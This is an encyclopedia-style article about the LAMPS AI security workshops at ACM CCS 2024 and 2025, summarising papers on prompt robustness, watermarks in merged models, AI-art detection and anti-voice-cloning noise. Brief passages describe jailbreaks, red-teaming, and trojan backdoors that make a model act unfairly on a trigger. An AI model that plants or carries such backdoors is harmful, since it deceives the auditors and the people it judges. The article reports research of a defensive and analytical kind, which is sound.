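# LAMPS '24: the ACM CCS 2024 workshop on the privacy and safety of large AI models

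## The workshop, its organisers and its two editions

LAMPS, the ACM Workshop on Large AI Systems and Models with Privacy and Safety Analysis, is an academic meeting on the security of large AI models. It covers attacks on the models, ways to protect them and their users, and the use of the models to defend other computer systems. The first edition, held in Salt Lake City on 14 October 2024, had two keynote lectures and eleven papers. The second took place in Taipei on 13 October 2025, under a slightly different name. Both were held alongside the Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS), a leading annual research conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists.

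Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences rather than in journals, and a large conference usually has workshops on the days around it. A workshop covers one fairly narrow subject and lasts about a day. It has its own organisers and reviewers, often has its own proceedings, and suits early results or results too specialised for the main conference. Authors at the main conference face requirements that the LAMPS organisers did not set. For CCS 2026, the *Call for Papers* from SIGSAC, ACM's security group, requires authors to justify their choice of subject track and to add an appendix saying where to find the code, data and other material needed to evaluate the work.

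In 2024 the main conference ran from Tuesday to Thursday, with workshops on the Monday before and the Friday after. The programme outline of ACM CCS (2024) lists LAMPS as one of eight workshops on the Monday, alongside others on privacy, industrial control systems, healthcare and computing on encrypted data. Ten more met on the Friday, including AISec, a workshop on AI and security then in its 17th edition.

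### Scope and shared terms

The organisers use "large AI systems and models", or LAMs, as an umbrella term for image and speech generators, the systems engineers build on them, and above all large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a model trained on a large body of text to predict, and so produce, text.

Critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water, hospitals and communications networks, stood at the centre of the plan. In a two-page summary for the main conference proceedings, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *LAMPS '24*, called the effect of large models on the privacy and cybersecurity of such services a pressing concern. The call for papers on the workshop's own site, ACM's *Workshop on Large AI Systems and Models with Privacy and Safety Analysis* (2024), had the same emphasis and invited work under four headings:

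- **Secure large AI systems and models for critical infrastructure.** Most of the suggested topics here treat AI as a tool for defenders: gathering intelligence on threats, responding to incidents, finding vulnerabilities, managing network security and training staff. Regulatory compliance is on the list as well.
- **Privacy and security vulnerabilities of the models.** This heading covers new kinds of attack, techniques for preserving privacy, and secure computation, which allows a computer to work on data without seeing it in the clear.
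- **Data anonymisation and synthetic data.** Besides data protection, the organisers put intellectual property, cross-border data flows and deepfakes here.
- **Human-centric systems and models.** The topics run from the vulnerability of users to equity, explainability, usability, ethics and governance.

The programme was much narrower than the call for papers. Only one of the eleven titles mentions critical infrastructure, and none mentions governance or usability. Such narrowing is common, since organisers invite a wide range of work but can only select from what is submitted. The stated theme is therefore a poor guide to the workshop's research. Most of the papers deal with attacks on models or with detecting and tracing misuse, and have no particular tie to critical infrastructure such as power stations or hospitals.

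Nearly all of this research involves a threat model, the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. A defence may work against someone who can only type questions into a chatbot but fail against someone who has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Readers therefore need to know the threat model to judge a claim that a system is secure.

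An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong output. For a model *f* and an input *x* that the model handles correctly, the attacker looks for a change *δ*, no larger than a limit *ε*, that makes *f*(*x* + *δ*) wrong. With an image, *δ* might be a faint pattern spread over the pixels, and *ε* a cap on how much any one pixel may change. Text has no such natural scale, so researchers limit the number of letters or words the attacker may change, or require that the meaning stay the same.

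### Organisers and committee

Eight people organised the first edition: Bo Li, Wenyuan Xu, Jieshan Chen, Yang Zhang, Minhui (Jason) Xue, Shuo Wang, Guangdong Bai and Xingliang Yuan. The record of Li, Xu and colleagues' *LAMPS 2024 Chairs Welcome* (2024), the one-page foreword to the proceedings, lists all eight as authors and does not separate general chairs from programme chairs. The contacts for questions were Xue, with an address at Data61, the data research arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, and Shuo Wang, with one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Yang Zhang works at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute.

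The LAMPS programme committee, which read and scored the submissions, had 25 members in nine countries, including eleven in the United States, four in China and three in Australia. Twenty worked at universities, two at Data61, and one each at Google, Google DeepMind and IBM Research. Several, including Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin and Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, have long records in machine learning security. Chen returned as keynote speaker a year later.

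### How the organisers selected papers

Authors had until 18 July 2024 to submit, and the organisers planned to notify them of decisions by 14 August. Final versions were due on 8 September. A full paper could have up to ten pages in ACM's two-column format, or twelve with appendices, and a short paper could have up to four pages. Papers that systematised existing knowledge could have up to fifteen pages, or seventeen with appendices. Submissions could not overlap substantially with work that the authors had already published or had under review at a journal or a conference with proceedings.

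LAMPS did not require authors to hide their names. AISec, which met the same week, did, according to its call in *17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2024). Anonymity keeps a famous name or university from swaying reviewers, though it works imperfectly in a field where many authors post their papers online before review. Reviewers who can see the names can spot conflicts of interest immediately.

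The July deadline covered talks as well as papers. The proceedings included only archival papers, meaning those submitted for formal publication and not just for presentation, and only if at least one author presented the work in person. The organisers planned to divide accepted papers between talks and posters by review score and novelty, but asked readers to treat them all as equally important. In the end, the programme had no poster session, and every paper on it had a slot for a talk. Attendees were to receive the proceedings on CD, and a copy was also to go to the ACM Digital Library, the Association's online archive.

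The workshop's site does not give the number of submissions, so the acceptance rate for the eleven papers is unknown. The 18% acceptance rate on the Association's page for *LAMPS '24* (2024), the organisers' summary, is for CCS as a whole, which has accepted 1,261 of 6,999 submissions over the years.

### The day in Salt Lake City

The programme ran from 9:20 in the morning to 4:30 in the afternoon.

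| Time | Session | Speaker or first author | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Keynote | Ben Zhao, University of Chicago | Progress and Challenges in Detecting Generative "AI Art" |
| 11:00 | I. Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence | Peng Gao, Virginia Tech | ThreatKG: An AI-Powered System for Automated Online Threat Intelligence |
| 11:10 | I | Zhisheng Zhang, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice-Activated Systems |
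| 11:20 | I | Hongying Zhang, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | How to Efficiently Manage Critical Infrastructure Vulnerabilities? Toward Large Code-graph Models |
| 11:30 | II. Adversarial Attacks and Robustness | Zhihao Dou, Duke University | Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models |
| 11:40 | II | Jiaqi Xue, University of Central Florida | TrojFair: Trojan Fairness Attacks |
| 11:50 | II | Kaijie Zhu, Chinese Academy of Sciences | PromptRobust: Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Models on Adversarial Prompts |
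| 14:00 | Keynote | Chaowei Xiao, University of Wisconsin, Madison, and NVIDIA | Emergent Threats in the Era of Large Language Models |
| 15:30 | III. Large Language Model Security | Tianshuo Cong, Tsinghua University | Have You Merged My Model? On The Robustness of Merged Machine Learning Models |
| 15:40 | III | Dylan Lee, University of California, Irvine | "Prompter Says" (on the language of jailbreak attacks) |
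| 15:50 | III | Maxim Chernyshev, Deakin University | Towards Large Language Model (LLM) Forensics Using Feature Extraction |
| 16:00 | IV. Secure Learning and Model Attribution | Jiaqi Xue, University of Central Florida | CryptoTrain: Fast Secure Training on Encrypted Data |
| 16:10 | IV | Fazhong Liu, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Detection and Attribution of Diffusion Model of Character Animation Based on Spatio-Temporal Attention |

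The eleven papers had ten minutes each, which in total was slightly less than the time given to the two keynotes. Zhao spoke on telling AI-generated images from human art, and Xiao on ways of tricking language models and of defending them. The session titles describe the papers only loosely. For example, the speech paper, which is about protecting voices from imitation, was in the threat intelligence session. Five of the first authors worked in the United States, five in China and one in Australia. Jiaqi Xue of the University of Central Florida was first author of two papers, both written with Qian Lou of the same university.

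The programme gives the forensics paper's title as ending in "Using Feature Extraction", but *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), a paper on securing the links between language models and outside tools, cites it with the ending "Using LLM-based Invocation Log Analysis". The same citation dates the proceedings to 2023, a year too early, so its version of the title could also be wrong. Still, such a specific difference looks more like a change of title before publication than a copying error, so it is worth searching for both titles.

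Five of the eleven papers have a programme committee member among their authors. Peng Gao is an author of the ThreatKG paper, Derui Wang of the speech paper, Minghong Fang of the one on multi-modal models and Tian Dong of the one on character animation. Tianshuo Cong and Xinlei He both worked on the paper about merged models. Counting organisers adds a sixth, the code-graph paper, whose authors include a Shuo Wang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. One of the eight organisers has the same name and university.

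Such overlap is common at workshops, because the people best able to review a new subject are often the ones writing about it, and there may be few of them. Christian Wressnegger and Edward Raff, for example, each reviewed for AISec in 2024 and had papers in it. Conferences normally keep reviewers away from their own papers and those of close colleagues. LAMPS took submissions through HotCRP, a widely used review system that lets authors declare such conflicts, but the workshop's call for papers set out no conflict rule of its own.

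The Association published the workshop's proceedings as a separate volume on 19 November 2024, five weeks after the meeting. The summary by Li and colleagues came out on 9 December in the main conference's proceedings (pages 4888 and 4889).

### The second edition and the new name

LAMPS met again on Monday 13 October 2025 in Taipei, again the day before the main conference. More events ran alongside it than in 2024. ACM CCS's *Co-located and Sponsor Events* (2025) lists ten others that day, including a workshop on deepfakes and disinformation and another on systems driven by machine learning. AISec returned on the Friday, when there was also a workshop on human-centred AI privacy and security, a topic close to the fourth heading in the LAMPS call.

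Seven of the eight original organisers stayed on, while Yang Zhang does not appear in the 2025 lists. Lam, Liu and colleagues' *LAMPS 2025 Chairs Welcome* (2025) lists eleven chairs, including the four newcomers Kwok-Yan Lam, Xiaoning Liu, Derui Wang and Ruoxi Sun. The two-page summary for the main proceedings, by Lam, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LAMPS '25*, lists the same people except Sun, ten in all. Liu, of RMIT University in Melbourne, co-chaired the programme committee.

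That committee grew from 25 members in 2024 to 31, but only seven of the 25 stayed on. Derui Wang moved up from committee member to chair. Yuxin Cao of the National University of Singapore, an author of the 2024 speech paper, joined as a reviewer. Committee members Fang, Dong and Cong had also been authors the year before.

Pin-Yu Chen gave the 2025 keynote. Chen is a principal research scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center and a co-author of a book on the adversarial robustness of machine learning. According to the abstract on the LAMPS site, the talk presented a single computational framework for testing and improving the safety of generative AI, and applied it to four problems:

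- the risks of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data and can weaken its refusals;
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose to find its faults, and defences against jailbreaks, inputs meant to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse;
- the use of carefully worded prompts to find and repair safety faults;
- detection of AI-generated content that still works when someone tries to evade it.

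These topics overlap considerably with the first year's keynotes, in which Xiao also spoke on red-teaming and jailbreaks, and Zhao on detecting generated content.

The name, however, had changed from "Privacy and Safety Analysis" to "Privacy and Security Analysis", which kept the abbreviation intact. In computing, security usually means protection against someone who intends harm, while safety is broader and includes harm that no one intended, such as a model giving dangerous advice to an ordinary user. Neither summary gives a reason for the change, and the abstract is identical in both years apart from the title. The keyword "safety" in the 2024 summary was replaced by "security" in 2025. The four headings in the call for papers stayed the same.

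The organisers most likely changed the name to match what they had been doing all along. In the 2024 call for papers, the word "safety" appears only in the title, whereas "security" and "cybersecurity" appear throughout. Safety was still a subject in Taipei, since the word appears throughout Chen's abstract.

The rules for authors were largely the same as in the first year, including the choice between talks and posters and the requirement to present in person. The 2025 website does not list the accepted papers. The proceedings came out on 1 December 2025, again in a separate volume from the main conference proceedings.

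The conference moved to The Hague for 15 to 19 November 2026, and ACM CCS (2026) issued a call for workshops that February. AISec held its 19th edition there on the first day (AISec, *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*, 2026). No page for a third edition of LAMPS has been found.

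## Studies that measured existing models and safeguards

Two of the workshop's papers and one of its keynotes dealt mainly with models and safeguards that other people had built. They measured how well language models cope with altered instructions, whether an owner can still recognise a model after someone has merged it with another, and how well people and software can tell AI images from human art. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024.

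### Altered instructions: PromptRobust

People who use a language model on a batch of data usually attach the same instruction, or prompt, to every item. For example, the prompt might ask whether a film review is positive or negative. Earlier robustness tests had mostly altered the items, but *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) altered the prompt, because one faulty prompt can spoil the answers to every item.

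Zhu and colleagues adapted seven existing methods of attacking text. At the character level, the methods introduce typos, so that "determine" becomes "Qetermine". At the word level, they substitute synonyms or other words that fit the context. At the sentence level, they add irrelevant text to the end of the prompt, either a random string of ten letters and digits or a phrase such as "and true is true". At the level of meaning, the researchers wrote prompts in six other languages, including Chinese, Arabic and French, and translated them into English, which makes the phrasing slightly foreign, like a non-native speaker's.

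Their measure is the performance drop rate, the fraction of its original score that a model loses when the prompt is altered. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the rate is 1 − 60/90, or 0.33. A fall from 60% to 30% is also 30 points, but the rate is 0.50. A negative rate means that the model scored higher with the altered prompt.

The study covers eight tasks, including sentiment analysis, translation and mathematics, across 13 datasets. For each of five models and each dataset, Zhu and colleagues applied all seven methods to three prompts of each of four types, which would make 5,460 altered prompts. Vicuna and Llama 2 gave meaningless output on four of the datasets, and excluding those cases leaves 4,788.

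| Level | Method | Average performance drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | 0.21 |
| Character | DeepWordBug | 0.17 |
| Word | BertAttack | 0.33 |
| Word | TextFooler | 0.31 |
| Sentence | CheckList (random string) | 0.12 |
| Sentence | StressTest (irrelevant phrase) | 0.11 |
| Meaning | Translated prompts | 0.22 |

Changing words did the most harm. The paper's introduction gives the average drop for word-level changes as 39%, but its results section gives 33%, and the detailed figures support the lower number. Many altered prompts had almost no effect while some caused severe drops, and for every method the standard deviation is larger than the average. The effect of any one altered prompt is therefore hard to predict.

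The average drop also depended on the type of prompt. It was 0.21 for prompts that included three worked examples and 0.33 or 0.34 for those without. It made almost no difference whether the prompt only described the task or gave the model a role, such as translator.

The scores on the altered prompts are closer to a worst case than to everyday use. The character and word methods try out changes and keep the ones that lower the score, going through the dataset about 100 times on average for each prompt. Zhu and colleagues present the altered prompts as stand-ins for ordinary users' mistakes, and at least 85% of the people they surveyed found the wording acceptable, but ordinary users' typos are not selected to lower the score.

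Differences between models were larger than those between methods. The average drop was 0.69 for Vicuna, an open chatbot with 13 billion weights, and 0.51 for Llama 2. It was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.13 for Google's small Flan-T5-large, and 0.08 for both GPT-4 and Google's 20-billion-weight UL2.

GPT-4's score is weaker evidence than it looks. Running the search against GPT-4 would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues tested it only with prompts they had made against ChatGPT. Such prompts lose most of their effect on other models. For example, ChatGPT's most damaging BertAttack prompts lowered the scores of Flan-T5-large and UL2 by only 5% and 8%. UL2's own result of 0.08 is more impressive than GPT-4's because it came from prompts tailored to UL2.

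All of these scores come from models that are now several generations old. The closest recent evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

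The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the weakest of the 12 models in the paper's main chart scored 18.6%.

A model that is right 96% to 98% of the time would get four unrelated questions in a row right only 85% to 92% of the time, so much of this fall may come from occasional errors of any kind rather than from rewording in particular. The exam also differs from PromptRobust. Kelly and colleagues did not search for the most harmful wording, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, which PromptRobust did not test. The results do suggest that the best current models occasionally get variants of an easy question wrong, whereas Vicuna did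 so routinely.

### Watermarks and fingerprints in merged models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people often fine-tune copies for special purposes. Merging combines such copies by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. In *Have You Merged My Model?*, Cong, He and colleagues (2024) merged two models in under two minutes on a single graphics processor. Merging also makes theft easy, since someone can merge a published model into their own and claim the result as original work. The study tested whether two existing ways of proving ownership would expose this theft.

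The simplest merging method in the study is task arithmetic. It takes the difference between each fine-tuned model and the base model they both came from, multiplies each difference by a chosen share, and adds the results to the base. Suppose that one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 in a copy tuned for chat and 0.40 in a copy tuned for mathematics. The differences are +0.20 and −0.10. With a share of 0.6 for the chat model and 0.4 for the mathematics model, the merged weight is

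0.50 + (0.6 × 0.20) + (0.4 × −0.10) = 0.58.

The same sum, repeated for some seven billion weights, gives the merged model.

A refinement called TIES-merging first discards the smaller differences. Where the remaining ones have opposite signs, it keeps only those with the sign that has the larger total magnitude, so in this example it would ignore the −0.10. Another technique, DARE, sets a random subset of the differences to zero and scales up the rest. It can precede either of the other two methods.

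Cong and colleagues merged two descendants of Meta's Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B-chat refused 78% of 50 forbidden questions but solved only 18% of 50 school mathematics problems. WizardMath-7B refused 22% and solved 52%. The best merged model refused 86% and solved 50%, so a thief who merged the two models could keep the first's tendency to refuse and nearly all of the second's mathematical ability.

They then marked the chat model in two ways:

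- **The watermark** is a signal in the weights themselves. Users often round a model's weights to 8-bit whole numbers to save memory, and many slightly different full-precision values round to the same number. The owner can therefore adjust the full-precision weights without changing the rounded ones. The rounded model behaves normally, while the full-precision version answers with "You have activated the watermark".
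- **The fingerprint** is a set of secret questions with a fixed answer, which the owner trains the model to memorise. The owner can later put the questions to a suspect model and see whether the answer comes back.

Before merging, the watermark appeared in 98% of 200 tests and the fingerprint appeared in all eight of its tests. Training the fingerprint into the chat model lowered the model's scores on both ability tests by four percentage points each.

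Cong and colleagues focused on merged models that kept at least 70% of each parent's special ability, reasoning that weaker models would not be worth stealing. The watermark's highest detection rate in these models was 0.225, while the fingerprint was detected in all eight checks on every model.

The watermark remained detectable in some other merged models, but it had ruined most of them. When DARE and TIES were used together and the chat model had a share of 30% or more, the merged model produced the watermark message even in its 8-bit version, where the message should have stayed hidden, and could do little else. The owner could easily identify such a model, but it would be useless to a thief. The clearest exception was plain task arithmetic with a 90% share for the chat model. The watermark appeared in 92% of tests, and the merged model still refused 76% of the forbidden questions. But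 it solved only 22% of the mathematics problems, so merging had added little to the chat model.

The study used only one pair of small models from the same family, so the result may not hold for other models. With 50 questions per ability, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The cut-off for mathematics was 36.4%, so a merged model with 19 correct answers counted as a success and one with 18 did not. Several fingerprinted models missed the cut-off by one question. Eight checks are also very few, but luck is unlikely to explain eight successes in model after model.

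Whether the fingerprint survived also depended on the merging method. Under task arithmetic, it disappeared when the chat model's share was 30% or less, and only three of the eight checks succeeded at 40%. Those merged models had lost most of the chat model's tendency to refuse, so Cong and colleagues did not count them as good copies.

Later work confirms that the fingerprint's survival depended on these conditions. Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MERGEPRINT*, tested the same fingerprinting method on the same two models. When WizardMath carried the fingerprint and had a 50% share of the merge, the detection rate was 0.08 under task arithmetic and zero under TIES, although the merged models still did well at mathematics. When the chat model carried it, the rate under TIES was 0.99 with a share of only 30%. Yamabe and colleagues' explanation is that the chat model's abilities withstand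 merging unusually well, and the fingerprint survives with them. A fingerprint in a different model may not survive.

Their own method, MergePrint, prepares the fingerprint for merging. The owner cannot know which models a thief will merge with theirs, so MergePrint simulates a merge by diluting the owner's model with the base model until only a tenth of the fine-tuning remains. It then adjusts the owner's weights until even the diluted model gives the secret answer. To keep this adjustment small, it first searches for a nonsense question that already makes the secret answer more likely, while checking that the base model does not give it. The process takes less than ten minutes.

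MergePrint's fingerprint in WizardMath had a detection rate of 1.00 under both task arithmetic and TIES, even when WizardMath made up only 10% of the merged model. The fingerprint never appeared in seven unrelated or unmarked models, where a match would have supported a false accusation. It usually survived merges of several models, but adding Swallow-7B, a model with extra training in Japanese, removed it under TIES. MergePrint also does not protect against distillation, in which a thief trains a new model on the old one's answers. The new model would hardly ever see the secret question, so it would be unlikely to learn the reply.

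### Telling AI images from human art

Ben Zhao's keynote also covered provenance, in this case of images. Some sellers pass off AI images as human work, and companies that ban such images need a way to spot them. The abstract on ACM's workshop site mentions a study with more than 4,000 artists and concludes that no solution is ideal and that combining artists and software may be the best hope. It does not name the study, but the description fits *Organic or Diffused* (2024), by Ha, Passananti, Zhao and colleagues, which was part of the main conference that week.

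Ha and colleagues collected 280 works from 53 artists in seven styles, from anime to watercolour. They used software to caption some of these works and gave the captions to five image generators, including Midjourney v6, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, which produced 350 matching images. They removed signatures from the human works, with the artists' consent, because AI images seldom have them.

Five automated detectors then judged the images: the commercial services Hive, Optic and Illuminarty, and the research tools DIRE and DE-FAKE. The human judges were 177 crowdworkers, 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media, and 13 artists with a record of spotting AI images. Each person saw 20 pictures. The figures exclude "not sure" answers.

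| Judge | Accuracy | Human art mistaken for AI | AI images mistaken for human art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| Professional artists | 75% | 24% | 25% |
| Expert artists | 83% | 21% | 15% |
| Hive | 98% | 0% | 3% |
| Optic | 91% | 24% | 1% |
| Illuminarty | 73% | 67% | 5% |
| DE-FAKE | 50% | 42% | 56% |
| DIRE (best version) | 55% | 99% | 1% |

Optic had higher overall accuracy than the experts, but it would have wrongly flagged about one human artist in four as using AI, which is a serious error for someone who makes a living from commissions.

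The two research tools did little better than chance because they were trained on other kinds of images. DIRE's training images were of bedrooms, faces and everyday objects. DE-FAKE was right 92% of the time on images made from ordinary photo captions, but only about half the time on images made from art captions.

The experts relied on their knowledge of how artists work. They noticed a sketch with lines that neither pencil nor charcoal would make, and a watercolour with white on top of dark paint, which transparent paint cannot produce. This approach misled them when a human artist had been careless. In one painting of a moonlit bedroom, they took the slightly misplaced shadow of a window latch for a machine's mistake.

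Hive was less reliable at detecting AI images that someone had altered. Heavy JPEG compression lowered its detection rate only from 97% to 92%, and random noise lowered it to 89%. Glaze, a tool that Zhao's group had made to protect artists from AI imitation, lowered it the most, to 68% at the high setting. Glaze adds a barely visible adversarial perturbation that changes the style a model detects. Hive still classified most human works with Glaze as human. Ha and colleagues think this is because many artists use Glaze on their own work, so Hive's training data probably included few AI images with it.

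Ha and colleagues also paired Hive with one expert and, when the two disagreed, took the more confident verdict. On images altered with Glaze, the pair was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for Hive and 85% for the expert, and it missed 9% of AI images, compared with 20% for Hive alone. On unaltered images, however, accuracy fell from Hive's 98% to 92%, and the pair mistook 8% of human works for AI, while Hive alone mistook none. The pair is therefore more accurate overall only if slightly more than half of the images have been through Glaze. It makes more sense to consult an expert on suspicious or valuable pictures than on every picture. These figures are rough because the study included only 13 experts.

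Detectors and generators have both changed since the study, and its results give some idea of how quickly such findings become outdated. Hive could recognise images from nine generators at the time of the main tests and from 27 by April 2024. It was also harder to fool in June than in April when Ha and colleagues overlaid AI images with a photograph of a white wall, a trick from a Reddit post. But Firefly, the newest generator in the study, was the hardest for both Hive and the experts, who caught only 65% of its images. Ha and colleagues expect experts' methods to keep working as generators improve, but the Firefly result gives reason to doubt this. No repeat of the study with current generators has been found, so Hive's 98% is not a safe guide to how well detection works in late 2026.

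## Laboratory tests of new attacks and new defences

Five of the workshop's papers introduced a new attack or defence, which their authors tested themselves. Two describe attacks, one on models that handle several kinds of data and one on the fairness of a model's decisions. The other three describe ways to stop voice cloning, recognise artificial videos of people and spot jailbreaks. Chaowei Xiao's keynote also covered jailbreaks and defences against them. Authors who test their own defence usually choose the attacker too, so their results depend heavily on how capable that attacker is.

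### Attacks on multi-modal models and on fairness

A multi-modal model handles more than one kind of data, such as images, sound and text. Many convert each input into a list of numbers, so that a picture of a dog and the word "dog" get similar lists. *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, by Dou, Hu and colleagues, is about disrupting such models. An adversarial perturbation can make the model match a picture with the wrong text or sound, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Developers often build many applications on one such model, so an error in the model can affect them all.

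*TrojFair*, by Xue, Zheng and colleagues, is about trojans that target a model's fairness. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only in the presence of a chosen trigger. The attacker needs some control over the training data, the training process or the finished weights. A model that screens loan applications, for example, could treat two groups equally until the trigger appears, then make more mistakes about one of them. Auditors usually check fairness by comparing a model's results for different groups on ordinary data. This data does not contain the trigger, so a good result does not rule out a trojan.

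### Noise that spoils recordings for voice cloning

Perturbations can also protect people, as Glaze's do for artists. *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents Pivotal Objective Perturbation (POP), a method that uses perturbations to stop speech synthesisers from learning a voice.

POP's threat model assumes that a speaker adds faint noise to recordings before posting them online, and that an attacker downloads them to fine-tune a text-to-speech synthesiser. It also assumes that the speaker does not know which synthesiser the attacker will use, and that the attacker never gets a clean recording. POP therefore offers little to people whose unprotected recordings are already online.

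Earlier tools such as AntiFake tried to make the cloned voice sound like someone else. Zhang and colleagues object that the result is still clear speech, which a fraudster could use against a different victim. They want the synthesiser to produce speech that is no use to anyone. POP works as follows:

1. A synthesiser reads the text of a recording and produces its own version of the speech. A program converts both versions into spectrograms, which show how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and adds up the differences. The total is the reconstruction loss, a measure of the synthesiser's error.
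2. Ordinary training would now adjust the synthesiser's weights to reduce the error. POP leaves the weights alone and adjusts the recording.
3. The program works out which small change to the sound wave would reduce the error most, makes that change, and repeats the process 200 times. It never lets the noise exceed a fixed limit.
4. The speaker posts the altered recording. When an attacker trains a synthesiser on it, the error is already low, so there is little left for training to correct. The synthesiser learns the noise instead of the voice.

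For a recording *x* and a synthesiser *G*, POP looks for the noise *δ*, no larger than *ε*, that minimises the loss *L*(*G*(*x* + *δ*), *x*). Zhang and colleagues set *ε* at 8/255, or about 0.03. POP's noise reduces the model's error, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation increases it.

The "pivotal objective" is the reconstruction loss, which compares a synthesiser's output with the real recording. VITS, a widely used synthesiser, has five training objectives. One of them, the timing of the words, does not depend on the sound wave, so noise cannot affect it. Others are missing from some synthesisers. Most synthesisers do use a reconstruction loss, so noise aimed at it has a better chance of working on an unknown synthesiser.

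#### The unclarity score

Zhang and colleagues tested POP on two public collections of speech, LibriTTS (50 speakers) and CMU ARCTIC (18 speakers). They trained three synthesisers on the recordings and had Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribe the results. Their unclarity score is the word error rate of these transcripts:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct text.

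The score can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain any number of extra words. If the correct text has four words and the transcript has six wrong ones, the recogniser has made four substitutions and two additions, so the score is 6/4, or 150%. Real LibriTTS recordings score 14% because Whisper makes mistakes even with clear speech.

| Training recordings (LibriTTS) | MB-iSTFT-VITS | VITS | GlowTTS |
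|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 21.9% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| With random noise | 32.6% | 41.8% | 39.9% |
| With an older error-minimising noise | 99.7% | 116.1% | 102.6% |
| With POP | 127.3% | 105.6% | 109.8% |

The paper's headline result is the rise from 21.94% to 127.31%, the highest score in the main tests, on MB-iSTFT-VITS (a faster version of VITS). Once the score is near 100%, the recogniser gets almost nothing right, and further increases mostly reflect extra words. The older noise was already about as good as POP on LibriTTS. POP's clearest advantage was on CMU ARCTIC with MB-iSTFT-VITS, where it scored 98% and the older noise scored 59%.

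Human listeners agreed that speech from a synthesiser trained on protected recordings was unusable. In a survey with 61 valid responses, it scored 0.18 out of 5, compared with 4.50 for speech from the same synthesiser, MB-iSTFT-VITS, trained on unprotected recordings and 4.71 for real LibriTTS speech. However, the listeners heard only two clips for each method.

Noise made with one synthesiser also worked on others, though not equally well. When Zhang and colleagues made it with MB-iSTFT-VITS, the LibriTTS score was 124% on the closely related VITS and 76% to 81% on GlowTTS, which has a different design. On CMU ARCTIC, the older noise transferred to GlowTTS better than POP did.

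VITS and MB-iSTFT-VITS train on short excerpts, and for these two models POP adds noise only to an excerpt at a fixed position in each recording. The main tests also favour POP by assuming that the attacker trains on that same excerpt. When the attacker used random excerpts of one speaker's recordings, which Zhang and colleagues call more realistic, POP's score on VITS fell from 110% to 63%. Adding noise to the whole recording raised the score to 90%, but took about seven seconds per recording instead of two.

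Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the noise. A standard noise-reduction program lowered the score from 110% to 83%. The most effective of 13 other treatments, which combined five common changes to the audio, lowered it to 88%. They compared these figures with the result for the fixed excerpt, so the tests do not show how well the protection works against noise removal and random excerpts together.

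### SafeSpeech, the successor to POP

The same team, with two more authors, addressed several of these problems in a second system, *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They kept the reconstruction loss, but some pronunciation was still faintly audible in the cloned speech, so they added a second objective that pushes the synthesiser's output towards random noise. A third objective limits how much the protection changes the sound of the original recording.

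They also measured whether the cloned voice resembled the speaker's, which the POP tests had not done separately. A program turns each voice into a list of numbers and compares the lists, and a similarity above 0.25 counts as a successful clone. On LibriTTS, the average similarity for the five synthesisers that the team fine-tuned was between 0.47 and 0.67 without SafeSpeech and 0.20 or less with it. Word error rates rose to 93–102% on four of the synthesisers and to 58% on the fifth, StyleTTS 2.

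The protection was weaker on CMU ARCTIC and failed by the team's criteria. StyleTTS 2 still produced clear speech, with a word error rate of 17%, and the similarity was 0.267, just above the threshold.

Some synthesisers can copy a voice from a single short clip without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested their noise on five of these, although they had not designed it for such systems. Similarity fell from 0.885 to 0.094 on F5-TTS, but on FishSpeech it was still 0.301.

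The team also tested whether an attacker could undo the protection before training:

| Treatment of the LibriTTS recordings | Word error rate | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24% | 0.604 |
| SafeSpeech | 100% | 0.204 |
| SafeSpeech, then standard noise reduction | 69% | 0.233 |
| SafeSpeech, then DEMUCS, a neural network that removes noise | 57% | 0.284 |
| SafeSpeech, then MP3 compression | 94% | 0.261 |

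Zhang and colleagues describe the speech after DEMUCS as dissimilar and of low quality, although its score of 0.284 is above their threshold. That score is still far below 0.604, and a word error rate of 57% would make most conversations difficult. The protection would probably make fraud harder without reliably preventing it.

Stronger noise would help, but speakers also want their recordings to sound good. Halving the limit on the noise raised the similarity to 0.302 even when nobody tried to remove it. With the noise at full strength, 80 listeners rated the protected recordings 3.19 out of 5 on average for naturalness, and 98% of their answers identified the voice as the original speaker's. That quality may be good enough for a casual video but not for a professional recording. Attackers can also save a protected recording until better noise-removal software comes out, and the speaker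 cannot change the saved copy.

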